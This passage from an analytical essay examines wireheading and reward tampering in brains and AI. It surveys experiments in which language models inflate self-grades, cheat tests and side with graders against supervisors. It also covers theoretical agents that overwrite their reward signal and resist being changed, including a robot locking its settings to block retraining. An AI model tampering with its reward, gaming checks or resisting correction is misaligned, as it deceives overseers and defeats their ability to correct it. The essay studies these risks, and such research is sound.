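Specialists disagree about how often patients would ask for more current. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, a pioneer of brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system will lead people to "demand more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a major reward pathway to treat depression, replied that he had never seen even mild mania in these patients. He said that too much current at worst gave them a tingling feeling, like too much coffee. Mayberg and Schläpfer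 are rivals over where to put the electrodes, so neither is neutral. Mayberg's preferred target relieves distress without causing euphoria. One of her patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did.

An electrode meant to treat movement problems can also be rewarding. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report on a man with Parkinson's disease who got a "morphine like" sensation from switching his stimulator on and off, and became quite fond of it. If the switching mattered more than the current, his brain may have been responding to the change, as it would to a reward prediction error.

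Results from larger groups of Parkinson's patients are more reassuring. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of stimulation at the same site as this man's. In most of them, impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, became less common after surgery. One possible reason is that patients can then take less dopamine medication, which can itself cause these disorders. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) notes that some patients do develop new addictive behaviors after surgery, probably because an electrode was misplaced or their medication wasn't reduced enough.

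But these patients generally receive the same current whatever they do. No action brings a burst of reward, so learning has little to reinforce. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if patients had a button to trigger the stimulation.

*Deep Brain Stimulation Improves the Symptoms and Sensory Signs* describes a woman with severe pain from a spinal cord injury and electrodes in her midbrain. At home she could choose among several settings without knowing which was which, and she preferred a very weak one that averaged only 0.67 pulses per second. The stimulation relieved her pain, but the pain took several days to settle at a new level. A choice is much harder to reinforce when its effect takes days to appear than when it is immediate, as it was with the dial. Her doctors had also chosen the available settings in advance. The delay and the restricted settings might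 each help to prevent compulsive use, but comparing two patients can't show whether they do, especially since this woman's electrodes were in a different place from those of the woman with the dial.

Closed-loop stimulators, which switch on when they detect a particular pattern in the patient's brain activity, would be closer to the robot's decoder. Doctors already use them to treat epilepsy. Suppose one treated depression by stimulating a reward circuit whenever it detected activity associated with low mood. If the stimulation were rewarding, the patient might unintentionally learn to produce the low-mood pattern, much as the mice learned to produce the motor cortex pattern that brought them dopamine. A daily limit on stimulation would cap the reward, but the patient might still learn to reach the limit.

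### People who knew what the button did

Everyone who used these devices had some idea that the current went into their brain, but knowing this didn't stop the woman with the dial from overusing hers. She apparently also understood that her use was out of control, since she asked for limits. So someone can understand a reward source accurately and still exploit it.

We can't tell from these cases how often that would happen. Nearly all the patients were ill, and many got relief from pain, sleepiness or despair along with any pleasure. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case of compulsive use than one of sensible use over years. Delgado mentions in a single sentence that some mental patients had treated their own depression with portable stimulators, apparently successfully. If many people did this without trouble, the woman with the dial could be a rare exception.

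These patients learned what the current felt like by using it, after surgeons had implanted the electrodes, usually to treat a medical condition. The woman with the dial was looking for pain relief when she came across the erotic sensations. The German patient asked for more happiness only after he had tried 4 volts. Their behavior is good evidence about what can happen after a system has sampled a shortcut, but much weaker evidence about a system that understands the shortcut and has never tried it.

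## Could a system understand its reward source and still leave it alone?

Byrnes argues that a system could know exactly where its reward comes from and not want to interfere with that source. In his terms, a system wants something when the thought of it has a high value estimate, and knowing a fact about reward doesn't automatically change any value estimate. The argument depends on blocking, in which a cue gains little value if other cues already predict the reward. It applies to systems that choose plans by their learned value estimates, but not to planners that rank actions by predicted reward.

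### Money and the memory address

In *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, Byrnes imagines an AI system that gets reward in proportion to the money it earns. Early in training, the system forms a concept of money and learns to value the thought "I am about to earn money". Much later, it learns enough about computers to realize that its reward is a number at a memory address. The beliefs "I get reward when I earn money" and "I get reward when that address holds a large number" now fit its entire history equally well. But if the system can overwrite the number, only the second belief gives it a reason to do so.

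Byrnes expects the system to go on wanting money. Money already predicts the reward, so there is no reward prediction error to give credit to the address. Byrnes's later essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* calls this "Finders Keepers". A child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in the brain go with the same reward, but doesn't start to crave the signals.

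Suppose, for illustration, that each sale brings a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The system's forecast is the sum of the weights of its active concepts, and each of those weights changes by a tenth of the forecast error. After fifty sales, "money" has a weight of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. The system then learns about the address, and "address" is active alongside "money" at every later sale. The first error is 0.005, so "address" gains 0.0005. Its weight can never exceed about 0.003 this way, because the two concepts share the remaining error.

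Suppose the system once writes a reward of 10 into the address without earning any money. It has only "address" in mind, so its forecast is close to zero and the error is close to 10.

| | "money" | "address" |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 sales | 0.995 | 0 |
| After many more sales with both in mind | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| After writing a 10 once | 0.997 | 1.002 |
| After writing a 10 twice | 0.997 | 1.902 |

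A single contact is enough for "address" to overtake "money", and going back to selling wouldn't fully undo this. If the system sold again after one contact and kept both concepts in mind, it would forecast 2 and receive 1, so both weights would fall until they added up to 1, with each near 0.5.

Byrnes describes the first contact as a chicken-and-egg problem. The system that decides whether to overwrite the number wants money. If it understands the situation, it can foresee that overwriting the number would make it stop earning, which gives it a reason to refuse.

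Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent that understands its computer would see the same memory location behind every past success, and would be justified in concluding that future success requires only writing to it. They compare it to a grizzly bear that performs for fish until it realizes it can simply take them. But the bear already wants fish, because it has eaten them. The two sides disagree about whether the system would want the number in the same way. Bengio and colleagues are also describing an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously", so the two sides are partly discussing different machines.

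### How well does blocking hold?

The psychologist Leon Kamin first demonstrated blocking in rats, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). The closest animal match to the money example is an experiment in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013). Rats learned that they could collect sugar water during a sound, and the researchers then added a light. These rats later responded less to the light alone than rats that had only met the sound together with the light.

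When the team stimulated some rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived, those rats learned about the light anyway, much as Millard's rats did with a blocked sound. The difference from two control groups was clear on the first test trial but only borderline when averaged over three. The stimulation didn't make rats prefer a flavor of sugar water paired with it, so the sugar seeming better probably wasn't why they learned about the light. Like the memory address, the light came with every reward, and rats learned little about it until the stimulation added an error.

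However, Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing the amount of a reward, or how it looks or tastes, undoes blocking and restores learning about the newer cue. Outside a worked example, money would rarely predict reward perfectly. Suppose a sale brings a reward of 0.5 or 1.5 at random. "Money" can predict only the average, while the number at the address matches every reward exactly.

Byrnes replies that credit goes mainly to things that come slightly *before* the error, and the number at the address usually arrives too late to be a useful forecast. But this depends on the engineering. If the system could read the number a moment before the learning rule used it, and "address" counted in proportion to that number, credit would gradually shift from "money" to "address". With the same learning rate, over 200 sales, "money" would fall on average from 1 to about 0.1 and "address" would rise to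 about 0.9. The system could come to want a high number at the address without ever having written one.

Blocking also fails if the system can write to the prediction error. In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons whenever food arrived, both while the rats learned a first cue and after the researchers added a second. The rats learned about the second cue just as well as they learned about an unblocked control cue. If the stimulation had acted as extra reward, the rats should have come to expect it during the first stage, and the first cue should then have blocked the second. The stimulation instead seemed to act as an error that never becomes expected.

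Usypchuk and colleagues go too far in saying this settles the debate over whether dopamine signals reward or error. They also accept that some dopamine neurons may signal reward, and the mice that chose between fat and stimulation did learn to expect the stimulation. But if the money-earning system could write a false error, as in Redish's model of addiction, "address" would keep gaining credit no matter how well money predicted the reward.

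### Access at the start, or later

If Byrnes is right, the answer depends heavily on when the system gets access to its reward channel. He thinks developers will quickly find that a "baby" system with easy access uses the channel to the exclusion of everything else. A new system has no established wants to hold it back, and its random exploration will soon include using the channel. Asked of a smart adult system that gets access later, his answer is "maybe, maybe not".

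Knowing about the shortcut early could also matter, even without access to it. If the system has "address" in mind from the first sale, the two concepts share each error equally and both settle at 0.5. The system would then put half its value on the address before tampering with anything.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when agents have a shortcut from the start. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Meeting a need brought reward. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it.

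Metoyer proved that the shortcut was worth little, since relieving needs could never bring more than 0.75 in total reward per episode. He calculated that the best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each use restored the task in every run.

This supports Byrnes's warning about early access, though not quite in the way he describes. The agents with the reset action kept choosing actions almost at random. Early access to the reset seems to have kept them from learning the task more than it made them dependent on it. Metoyer also didn't train any agents before giving them the reset, so the experiment can't show whether late access is safer.

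The distinction between a baby and an adult is harder to apply to the proposed hybrid. Byrnes assumes a learning system that starts out knowing nothing, but a cortical model trained on recordings of adults might already represent drugs, computers and pleasure before its drive module sends the first reward. The concepts of company and of a reward signal would then both be available when rewards begin, so company would not have the advantage of being learned first.

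The argument might still hold because credit goes to thoughts that are active when reward arrives, and people seldom think about their neurons while enjoying a conversation. But if engineers explained the drive module to the robot on its first day, it would be more likely to think about the module when rewarded. For the hybrid, late access would have to mean access after it has learned through reward to want other things, because intelligence alone wouldn't be enough.

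### Turning down a drug

Many people believe cocaine would feel very good but have no urge to take it. *Reward button alignment*, another essay by Byrnes, points out that people get addicted by trying drugs, not by learning that they exist. *Prelude to Passion*, a study of how cocaine users' brains respond to drug cues, notes that people who have never used cocaine lack users' learned responses to these cues. Byrnes also thinks that someone with a family would be horrified at neglecting it for brain stimulation, while someone hooked on the stimulation might be just as horrified at giving it up for a family. On this view, a person's wants depend heavily on which reward they experienced first.

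Drug refusal is rather weak evidence for blocking, though, because people have many other reasons to say no, including health, the law and what their friends would think. A robot might have none of these reasons. Another participant in the Numenta discussion raised this objection and suggested that social experience had trained Byrnes to see wireheading as shameful. Byrnes replied that a system shouldn't need specific training against wireheading. But a person who is tempted and refuses for fear of prison isn't an example of blocking, because under blocking the person wouldn't be tempted.

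Everyone who is addicted to cocaine first tried it with no experience of the drug, perhaps because of curiosity, unhappiness or a friend's recommendation. Getting that first dose also takes money and effort, while editing a settings file might require neither from the robot.

The parallel makes it plausible that a mind can understand a powerful reward and remain unmoved by it, but it isn't evidence of how long that would last in a system with constant access to the reward.

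### How the first contact could happen

Byrnes lists several ways his money-earning system might still come into contact with its reward source. It could change the number by mistake, while exploring its memory out of curiosity, or because it misjudged the consequences. A cosmic ray could also flip a bit at the address where the number is stored.

A reward the robot causes by tampering is more dangerous than one it receives by accident. If a cosmic ray gives the wheeled robot a huge reward while it is playing a tune in the corridor, the tune gets most of the credit. The resulting superstition may be a nuisance, but it doesn't direct the robot to the drive module. If the robot causes the same reward by editing the settings file, it is thinking about the file when the reward arrives, so the file gets the credit.

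That makes curiosity the most worrying cause. A curiosity drive can make the robot want to find out what a setting does, even if the setting has no value of its own. The robot might foresee that changing the setting would change what it wants, and hold back. But curiosity is strongest where the robot is least able to predict what will happen.

Random exploration is less likely to produce the right edit, but it gets many chances. If the probability of an accidental edit were 1 in 10,000 per hour, a robot running for a year would have about a 58% chance of making one. A hundred robots that shared what they learned would accumulate the same hours in less than four days.

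*Reward button alignment* considers how someone might deliberately get a brain-like system to want a physical button that triggers its reward. Byrnes thinks a few "hits" would be enough, just as one delicious meal can send a person back to a restaurant, even if they have to book a table and work out the buses. Such quick learning makes a system useful, but it would also mean that a single mistake could have serious consequences.

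A system could also have a general wish to feel good. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, a wish for reward and nothing else. Byrnes thinks nearly all people have the weak kind and almost nobody has the strong kind, because their brains also credit food, friendship and much else for reward.

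A robot with several drives might develop a fairly large general wish of this sort. Suppose company, a charged battery and new discoveries each bring a reward of 1, and the thought "something good is about to happen" is active before all three from the beginning. That thought gains credit from all three rewards, while the thought of company gains credit only from company. Under the learning rule used for the money example, the general thought gets a weight of 0.75 and each specific thought gets 0.25.

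A visit to the friend is then worth 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. If the robot knows that editing the settings would bring reward, the edit is worth 0.75, only because the robot expects something good from it. The robot would rather see its friend, but at night, when the office is empty, the edit might be its best plan. With more drives, the general thought of something good would take an even larger share of the value. If that thought developed only after the robot had learned to value each specific reward, it would gain almost no value, as "Finders Keepers" implies.

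Finally, value can spread between similar thoughts. A robot that has learned to charge faster by adjusting its charger's settings may find the thought of adjusting other settings mildly attractive, possibly including the drive module's. *Reward button alignment* acknowledges that it is always hard to predict how a learned value estimate will extend to plans a system has never tried. A reader commenting on the essay points out that addicts sometimes look for an even better drug, so a reward they have experienced leads them to seek one they haven't.

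### Does a learner with a world model need the raw signal?

Byrnes bases his argument on learning from rewards and errors, but an animal that understands its surroundings can also use a reward as information. A robot that unexpectedly finds a friend in the library learns where to look next time, whether or not the visit changes how much it values company. A false reward signal would carry no such information, so perhaps a mature learner would be less easily led by it.

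Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested something close to this in mice. A mouse chose left or right, and each choice led to either an upper or a lower reward port. For example, left might lead to the upper port 80% of the time and the lower port 20% of the time, with the reverse for right. For long stretches, one port gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the researchers changed these reward odds from time to time.

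If a mouse goes left, unexpectedly lands at the lower port and gets a reward there, it should go right next time, because right usually leads to the lower port. The mice tended to do this. Their dopamine activity also reflected how the ports were linked, with a smaller response to arriving at one port after a reward at the other.

The researchers then stimulated the dopamine neurons of seven mice on a quarter of trials. Stimulation just after the left or right choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation when the mouse learned whether it had won had no detectable effect on its next choice, even though natural dopamine responses were largest at that moment. Silencing the neurons at that point, in another seven mice, made no difference either. The stimulated mice would poke their noses into a hole to get the same stimulation, so it was strong enough to affect their behavior.

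Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with a model much like the hybrid. One network, representing the cortex, learned only to predict the next observation. A second network learned values and actions from reward prediction errors. After training, the researchers froze both networks, but the model still adjusted its choices as the odds changed. It could do this because activity in the cortical network tracked which port was giving rewards, so each reward influenced the next choice as evidence about the ports.

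This is encouraging for Byrnes's view of late access, since a trained learner with a good model of its world may not change its behavior every time its reward signal spikes. But the mice received stimulation at random, whatever they chose, so neither side offered more of it. A robot that edits its settings file would get the false reward *because* of the edit, a moment after saving the file. That is much more like the stimulation that came right after a choice, which did reinforce the choice. And although the model could do without the raw signal from one trial to the next, it needed reward prediction errors over the longer run to teach the second network how to act.

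Dopamine may also do more than raise and lower values. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which. The rats linked cues to the events that came next, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues themselves didn't become valuable. If a false signal worked this way in the hybrid, it might distort the robot's predictions without giving it a reason to tamper.

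Dudhabhate and Costa think neuroscientists may soon either substantially improve the reward prediction error theory or abandon it. The money example doesn't depend on which happens, because a hybrid will follow whatever learning rule its engineers give it. The argument that a hybrid would behave as people do around drugs is less secure.

### Leaving the reward alone but not the module

A system that doesn't want to wirehead may still have a reason to interfere with its drive module. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares learning from reward to a demon that keeps editing an agent's desires. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain gradually switched his preference from chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects that an agent that understands this process will, by default, sabotage it to keep its current desires.

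The foresight that keeps the money-earning system away from its memory address could therefore lead it to tamper for a different purpose. If the robot values its friend's company and learns that the engineers plan to reward it for tidying instead, it might lock the settings file or keep the module from sending any reward that would change the robot's values. This wouldn't be wireheading, since the robot isn't seeking a higher reward. To leave the module alone, the robot would have to be indifferent to such changes or want the engineers to be able to make them. Byrnes thinks a system could come to want that, but blocking doesn't create that desire.

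## When do artificial agents take over their own reward, and what do they do next?

Blocking does not protect against a planner that ranks its actions by predicted reward, so such a planner may rewrite the drive module's settings even if it has never touched them. Theorists argued this more than a decade ago using imaginary agents. Researchers have since found milder versions of the problem in language models.

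### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an ideal planner a device they called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box first, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. If the world sends an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is the program it chose. At the start, the program passes everything on unchanged.

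Ring and Orseau's agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No real computer could run AIXI, but it helps show what an extremely capable planner would do with a given goal. The agents differ mainly in their goals.

For the reward maximizer, the reward is a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It therefore programs the box to replace that number with 1. The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give perfect reward. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

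P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure if honest behavior earns 0.5 on average, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. These are upper limits, and the agent may switch much earlier.

Two of the other agents also use the box. Whenever faking takes fewer steps than succeeding, the goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that would show it had reached its goal. The agent built to predict its observations has the box send something predictable, much as an error minimizer might hold its reward signal constant. Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time, because it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself.

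Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent, which values knowledge itself, may be the best basis for general AI. This would not help the wheeled robot if its curiosity were another number from the drive module. The robot would then be maximizing a report of how much it had learned, which it could overwrite like the module's other outputs.

### Hibbard's reply

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard accepted that reward maximizers would use the delusion box, but denied that every capable agent would. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he recommends building agents that learn a model of their surroundings and value particular states of the world in that model, instead of the signals they receive.

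Suppose the robot can set its reward to 1 at every step, while looking for real company brings an average of 0.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that maximizes reward values the two options at 10 and 6, so it overwrites the reward. A planner of Hibbard's kind uses its model to predict that, after the overwrite, the robot will be alone in a room with a reward of 1 stored in its memory. If the planner values only company, it assigns that plan a value of 0.

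Hibbard offers his own motives as evidence. He doesn't start using methamphetamine, because his model of the world predicts that the drug would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. Byrnes makes much the same argument about the money-earning system.

The approach needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems than wireheading, such as shooting itself with a pistol that it takes for a hair dryer. That is true, but the hybrid could also go wrong without any error of prediction. Its cortical model could predict every camera frame correctly while the engineers' decoder still mistook a poster for company. A strong planner would make the decoder's errors matter more, because it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, which may well be one that the decoder has overrated.

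### What was the reward for?

A planner that receives reward has to work out what causes it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this leads an advanced agent to wirehead. When engineers send a large reward because they like some state of the world, the agent can conclude that either the state or the sending of the reward mattered. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because every reward the agent receives has been sent.

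In an example in The Decoder, a box displays a number and a camera reads it to give the agent its reward. The number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees, so the agent tests which one determines its reward by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between them. It then remembers receiving the number on the paper, which refutes the idea that its reward is the number on the box. From then on, it tries to maximize the number the camera sees, regardless of what the box displays.

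The robot could run a similar test with the poster of the nurse. In the earlier example, the poster would be worth about 9 if it triggered the face detector, while going to the friend's office was worth about 2.8. Checking the poster and going back takes two steps, so if the poster gives no reward, the delay lowers the value of the office visit to about 2.3. If the poster works, the robot gains about 6.2 compared with going to the office. The test is worth making if the robot thinks there is at least an 8% chance that a picture of a face would trigger the detector.

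A system that acts on learned values might discover the same thing and keep visiting its friend, whereas the discovery immediately changes how a planner ranks its plans.

Five conditions have to hold for the argument to apply to the hybrid:

| Condition | Would the hybrid meet it? |
|---|---|
| It chooses actions by predicted future reward | The planner would. The frozen predictor and the error minimizer would not. The reward-trained model might come to do so. |
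| It can think of both explanations | Probably, if it understands cameras and computers as an adult does. Current brain models give no sign of this. |
| It isn't almost certain from the start that the outcome is what counts | Unclear |
| It can test the difference cheaply | Yes for the poster, less clearly for the settings file |
| It can secure the signal even if people object | Not the wheeled robot, but perhaps a much more capable system |

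Training on recordings matters most for the third condition. People usually assume that praise is about what they did, and a network trained on their brain activity might inherit that bias. But the planner's reward predictor was added later and trained on the drive module's output, so it may lack this bias.

Even a strong bias might only delay the discovery. Suppose the robot assigns a 5% probability to the idea that any face triggers the reward. That is too low to justify a test, but one day it stops in front of the poster by accident and receives a reward. If it thinks that it would otherwise be rewarded with nobody present only 1% of the time, the probability rises from 5% to 84%.

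### A bad test or a false score

An agent can also get undeserved reward from an accurate signal, as the boat that circled for power-ups did. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training shapes a model's motives, describes an AI system that earns reward when its user's heart rate, sleep and step count look healthy. The system would be wireheading if it set its own reward to infinity, and exploiting a badly chosen measure if it forced the user to exercise under threat of death. The commenter adds that an agent could arrive at either strategy by planning or by trial and error.

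Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, make a similar distinction, although they count wireheading as one kind of "reward hacking", the usual name for exploiting a flawed reward. Engineers can replace a badly chosen measure with a better one, but that doesn't help if the agent controls the reading.

Most reports of reward hacking in current language models concern tests with loopholes. For example, a model might make a program pass its checks without making it work. The newest models do this less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated at least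 10% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about what a model would do if it could write its own reward.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models that ability in a simple form. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

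- In the control version, an outside score of the answer set the reward.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside score still set the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's own grade was the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. In the control version, the outside score was about 0.20.

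The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on reward. The average grade exceeded the outside score by about 0.55 in the honest version and 0.92 in the selfgrade version, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. For film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, inflation was about 0.20 in the selfgrade version and close to zero or negative in the honest version.

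Africa and Ting also proved that a planner should prefer the false grade, assuming the shortcut is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1. If honest work gives at most R, which is less than 1, then taking the shortcut now is better by at least 1 − R, however heavily the planner weights future reward.

The two models did not need to reason like this, because training strengthened whatever they had done before a high reward. That included both the answer and the grade, so a poor summary with a perfect grade got as much credit as a good one. The models didn't always lose their skill at the task, though. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A robot that had found an internal shortcut might also keep doing some useful work, which would make the shortcut harder to notice.

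This is the recent experiment closest to the internal-signal route. A drive module that used the cortical model's own estimate of how well things were going would give the model much the same power over its reward as the selfgrade version did. But the models in the experiment had to name a grade on every round, so they couldn't miss the shortcut. The experiment measures what happens once a learner has such a channel, and gives little evidence of how readily a learner would find a hidden one.

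Engineers might try to prevent this by not rewarding the grading itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried something similar with Qwen3.5-2B, another small model. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training used that rating as the answer's reward. The rating reply was rewarded only for containing a valid number. The model could therefore learn to give answers it would rate highly, but it had no direct pressure to raise its ratings.

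Zhong ran this 60 times, in two versions with different ways of requesting the rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models wrote that they had feelings, some wrote that they loved the universe, and some produced hyphenated nonsense. One learned to write in its answer that it deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model already tended to rate itself highly before training. Still, the results suggest that leaving a decoder out of the reward training wouldn't stop a cortical model from learning whatever the decoder overrates. Different copies might also learn quite different things, like the mice that chose between fat and stimulation.

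### Siding with the grader

A model can seek reward long before it has any way to alter that reward. Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score will behave the same way whenever helping raises the score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reward training, without safety training. The method had three steps:

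1. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The grader's supposed preference had a larger effect later in training. A copy from early in the run broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a copy from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points.

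The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the documents described style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices between two parties that weren't graders changed much less, so the later models probably hadn't just become more suggestible. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

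The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and it may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find it. This suggests that reward training can make a model more capable without making it tailor its behavior to its grader. It doesn't refute the original result, because the replication was a project for a training course and Olmo's reward training differed from o3's.

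None of these models altered a reward, but they acquired the kind of motive that would make altering it attractive. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal, for example to avoid being retrained. Such a model might not seek a high reward for its own sake.

Findings also differ on how far a habit of cheating spreads. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks. Once the model learned to cheat, it could also misbehave seriously in other ways. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find.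 It cheated readily on graded tasks but otherwise refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary version. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader easy to see.

If a hybrid learned in this narrower way, it might behave well for months in ordinary rooms but behave differently whenever it noticed its drive module. Engineers who tested it only on ordinary tasks would learn little about how it treats its reward.

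### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

No laboratory would deliberately reward o3 for caring about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), explains how training can strengthen a trait that the reward ignores. If T is how common a trait is in a model's outputs, one training step changes it by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to track how traits spread by natural selection. (The full version has a second term, which is zero for any trait that can be judged from the output alone.)

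Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about its grader. Those answers are right 60% of the time, and the others 50%. A training step multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.1 and scales down the wrong answers so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The share of answers that involve the grader then rises from 20% to about 20.3%. If every step changed the odds of such answers by the same factor, their share would reach about 66% after a hundred steps, even though the reward depends only on whether answers are right.

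Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The formula predicted this change closely.

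*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when training favors thinking about reward over skills that suit a single task. In the model, a system can do well in each training environment by learning skills specific to that environment or by working out what earns reward there. Suppose training lasts 10,000 rounds. With one environment, the system can practice the same specific skills in every round. If the rounds are split evenly across a thousand environments, it has only ten rounds to practice each set of skills, but it can still practice working out what earns reward in all 10,000. More varied training therefore favors this general habit, which can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

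The model assumes that thinking about reward carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do, and that it helps on average. Its author warns against taking the details seriously. One commenter objects that thinking about reward also has a downside, and won't be worthwhile if the system needs all the local skills anyway. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework, developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training has this effect.

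If varied training does favor reward-seeking, that is a problem for the hybrid. Its designers would want to train it in many places with several drives, so that it didn't just learn its way around one corridor. But the same drive module computes the reward in every room, so working out what the module responds to would be useful everywhere. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of several motives that training may favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

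### Idle or on guard?

Ring and Orseau expected their ideal reward maximizer to protect itself after taking over its own reward. In the second half of their paper, the surroundings can change the agent's program. The delusion box already gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can only lose by being changed into something that no longer uses the box. In the simple case they analyze, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A robot that had set its reward to the maximum might instead be as passive as a rat that presses a lever all day, and its engineers could then switch it off and correct the fault.

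That result depends on how reward reaches the agent. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees clearly and can reason as well as before. They contrast this with people on drugs. The goal-seeking and predicting agents in their paper have to replace what they see, which blinds them to danger. The robot's routes to reward differ in the same way. If it parks in front of a poster, it has to keep its camera there and may not notice an engineer approaching from behind, whereas editing the settings file leaves the camera free to look elsewhere.

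A very high reward could also damage the robot's ability to act. Under the simple learning rule from the camera-tilting example, a reward of 1 made a tilt somewhat more likely, but a reward of 1,000 would raise the log-odds of the robot's last action by about 490. The robot would then do almost nothing else, so if it had just turned left, it would keep turning left until its battery ran out. A planner with frozen weights would be unaffected, as would a robot that set its reward to a steady 1 and had come to expect it. With γ at 0.9, that robot's value estimate would settle at 10, its reward prediction error would be 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and its existing skills would stay as they were.

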